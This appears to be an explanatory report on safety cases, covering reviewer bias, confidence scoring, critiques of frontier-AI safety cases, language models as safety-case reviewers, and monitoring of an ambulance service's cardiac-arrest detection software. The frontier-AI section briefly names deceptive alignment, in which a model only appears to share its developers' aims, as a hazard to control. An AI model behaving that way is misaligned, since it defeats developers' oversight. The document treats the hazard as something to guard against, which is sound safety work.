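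The usual remedy for bias is to have someone look for evidence that supports the opposite conclusion. Reviewers can record what they find as defeaters, and SCSC has also published guidance on cultural changes that help avoid bias. Another remedy is to change what the author is trying to prove. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid told the Nimrod inquiry that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and identify where more work is needed, instead of arguing that the system is safe.

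The ambulance service could ask a second team to argue that the emergency-call software makes patients worse off. That team would probably begin with the randomised trial, the server failures and the ambulances sent to false alerts, whereas an author who wants the software approved might begin with its good results on the Danish recordings. The exercise takes time, and a team that knows the decision has already been made may not try very hard.

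### Whether safety cases work

Supporters of safety cases often point to the North Sea. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) observes that major accidents kept recurring in offshore oil until safety cases became compulsory, and then ceased. But the industry and its regulation also changed in other ways after the Piper Alpha disaster, and a short record is unreliable when accidents are rare. If major accidents happened once every ten years on average, a 20-year period without one would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

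Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found no better evidence. The main study of whether assurance cases work, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Other publications describe successful projects that used safety cases, but the projects differ too much to compare. Companies rarely share their safety cases, and no company wants to pay to assure the same system twice as an experiment.

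The three researchers outline a study in which engineers would assure aircraft software with a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log or the records that DO-178C requires. The researchers would compare how well each approach helped engineers understand the hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for familiar software, such as wheel braking, but reduces accidents for new software, such as a system that taxis an aircraft by itself. If this is right, safety cases would be most useful for systems like AI, but nobody has yet confirmed the hypothesis.

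There is just as little evidence about whether reviewers catch faulty arguments. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite review methods and lists of known fallacies, but no experiment in which researchers planted faults in a safety case and counted how many the reviewers found. An ambulance service could make a rough estimate for its own case by having two people review it separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other 10, with 6 in common. If their searches were independent and every fault was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be:

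12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 faults, so about four would remain. The real number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the other too.

### Putting a number on confidence

People who approve safety cases might like a single figure for how far to trust each one. Graydon and Holloway (2016) describe a method for this from Denney, Pai and Habli in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The analyst builds a Bayesian network (a diagram of uncertain quantities that depend on one another) that roughly follows the structure of the safety argument. The analyst grades each source of uncertainty at the bottom from Very Low to Very High, then calculates each higher item as a weighted average of those beneath it. For example, confidence that a computation is correct could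 be the average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof.

An average can hide a serious gap. Suppose a branch covers ten hazards with equal weights, and percentages replace the grades. The analyst is 95 per cent confident that the service has controlled each of nine hazards, but only 5 per cent confident about the tenth:

Weighted average: (9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86

Chance that all ten are under control, if they are independent: 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03

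The branch holds only if every hazard is under control, so 3 per cent is the more relevant figure. Even with 95 per cent confidence that each of the ten hazards is under control, the chance that all of them are would be only about 60 per cent.

Graydon and Holloway looked for implausible results from twelve proposed methods, including this one. They reproduced the inventors' worked examples for ten of the methods. Where possible, they then varied those examples, keeping the argument, weights and data similar so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Only two methods had any empirical assessment. A method with a counterexample might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to show that.

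Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) are more cautious. They also carry probabilities up from the evidence to the top-level claim, but only after establishing that the argument is logically sound. A branch with an uncontrolled hazard should fail that check and never receive a score. The final figure still depends on the probabilities that people assign to the evidence, so an approver should ask to see those too.

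### A critique of safety cases for frontier AI

Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now include safety cases in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say they think that research on these cases uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Researchers usually justify the approach by pointing to its use in other dangerous industries, but the paper argues that this justification fails unless they also adopt those industries' techniques.

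Their main objection is that most proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, which the developer argues is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and successful tests are only part of the argument. For an AI model, comparable decisions would include what to leave out of the training data.

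Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis inconsistent. One influential proposal considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so it is unclear at what point a fault such as a badly specified goal counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues also object that in Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template, evidence supports a claim directly, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

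Feakins and colleagues offer a GSN diagram as an alternative. Its top-level goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two dangers: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The diagram is an illustration based on evidence from published research, not a case for a particular model. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive detailed safety requirements.

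The AI researcher Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a safety case should itself bring together evidence about risk throughout development. That fairly describes good practice, but Habli, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that found only weak evidence for the value of safety cases. The critique establishes that frontier developers depart from other industries' practice, but not how much safer their models would become if they followed it.

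The objection about timing applies to smaller systems too. An author who started from the Copenhagen software's final test scores might never learn that filtering out background noise had also removed the sound of gasping.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing a safety case by hand is slow. A case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested whether language models could help. They converted four published GSN cases into text, including ones for an infusion pump and part of a self-driving car. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed each case against each of SCSC's four steps. Each model did every review five times with each of three prompt styles, for a total of 960 reviews.

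The models rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models disagreed about individual cases. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the level expected by chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons.

A human assessor then graded the reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, again with 1 as the best score. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 1.95, when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. GPT-4o did worst, at 3.59, when the prompt included neither. The reviews were generally best on well-formedness, but the models still missed some undeveloped goals and duplicate labels. They also reported faults that did not exist. For example, the infusion pump case used the label G3 for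 two goals, and Gemini reported that both lacked support when only one did.

Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so the grades can't be used to work out what share the models caught. One person assigned all the final grades. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Before using a current model, an ambulance service could plant known faults in a copy of its safety case and see which ones the model finds. Checking well-formedness is a sensible place to start because a person can quickly confirm whether a reported gap is real. For the evidence audit, the model would need the test reports and hospital data as well as the diagram.

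### Who should review claims about fairness

Safety engineers can review much of a fairness branch. They can see that a goal has no support, or that a test with 30 arrests is too small to rule out a 5-point gap. But they may not know that some Welsh speakers switch to English in an emergency, or that callers from a particular community distrust the ambulance service. SCSC points out that reviewers need extensive knowledge of the field to notice what an author has left out. For a fairness branch, the people the system affects have much of that knowledge.

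For the Welsh centre, a statistician should check the measures and the uncertainty in the results. Welsh speakers and people from other groups the software might serve badly should judge whether those measures match what they mean by fair treatment. Dispatchers can say whether the argument describes how they actually handle calls, and a specialist in equality law can check whether the law allows the service to treat groups differently. Most of these people will never have seen a GSN diagram, so someone should explain the argument to them in plain language.

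Reviewers need independence as well as knowledge, because those whom the developer pays or selects may hesitate to object. According to the McDermid Square, a diagram from Ministry of Defence guidance that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reproduce, a safety case needs more extensive arguments, more evidence and greater independence as the problem and its solution become less familiar. For fairness in AI, both are unfamiliar.

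Reviewers also need some power over the outcome, which Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients lacked. An ambulance service could let its fairness reviewers add defeaters that the author may answer but not delete. The accountable manager would then have to resolve each one or accept it openly before switching on the software.

### Which changes reopen which goals

A review applies to the system as it was when reviewed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence remains valid after a material change, which can involve people or tasks as well as hardware and software.

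The author can use the diagram to find what a change affects. If the change alters a context statement, such as the software version, the protocol or the district, the author reviews the goals beneath that statement again, then checks whether the goals above still follow.

| Change | Goals to reopen | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Corti updates the model | Detection, false alerts, differences between groups of callers | Replay recorded calls on the new version |
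| The centre takes over another district | Detection, false alerts, waiting times | Test the software on calls from that district |
| Many new dispatchers join | Response to alerts, recognition without alerts | Run simulated calls |
| A district loses an ambulance | Waiting times, and the limit on false alerts | Examine dispatch records |
| Hospitals change how they record arrests | Every goal that relies on those records | Compare old and new records for the same patients |

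The service can act on this only if it hears about the change, so its contract with Corti should require notice before every update. If the safety case has several modules, SCSC suggests a master document that lists the current version of each one, so the author can revise one module without reissuing the others. The service should also review the case on fixed dates, because some changes happen gradually. For example, the Nimrod fleet grew older and busier while its safety documents continued to describe the original design.

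### Live measures and targets

Some claims need continuous checking. Suppose the software normally detects 84 per cent of arrests and the centre handles 75 a month. The service could investigate whenever the software misses 19 or more in a month. With normal performance, this would happen by chance in about 3 per cent of months. If detection fell to 70 per cent, it would happen in about 84 per cent of months, so the service would probably notice quickly. But if detection fell only to 80 per cent, it would happen in about 16 per cent of months.

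A yearly limit on misses catches smaller declines. Among 900 arrests, the service would expect 144 misses at the normal rate and 180 if detection fell to 80 per cent. A limit of 165 would detect that decline about nine times in ten, with a false alarm in roughly 3 per cent of years. The safety case should link each limit to the goal it protects, so that exceeding the limit adds a defeater to that goal. It should also name the person who can switch the software off. Monitoring gives little protection if warnings come too late or the staff who see them have no authority to act.

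A measure can become misleading when people make it a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If managers reward dispatchers for recognising arrests quickly, dispatchers may record a suspicion before they have asked enough questions. If the contract rewards Corti for a high share of correct alerts, Corti could make the software raise alerts only in obvious cases, so it would miss more arrests. Either way, the reported figure would improve while patients received worse care.

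Pairing measures makes this harder. The service can report recognition time alongside the number of mistaken suspicions, and the share of alerts that were correct alongside the share of cardiac arrests detected. It can also have clinicians listen to a random sample of calls, including calls without an alert, and compare what they hear with the figures.

If Corti tries ten versions of the model on the same recorded calls and releases the one with the best score, part of the apparent improvement will be luck. The ambulance service should keep some recordings that Corti never sees, use them to test only the version it intends to install, and regularly replace them with newer calls.
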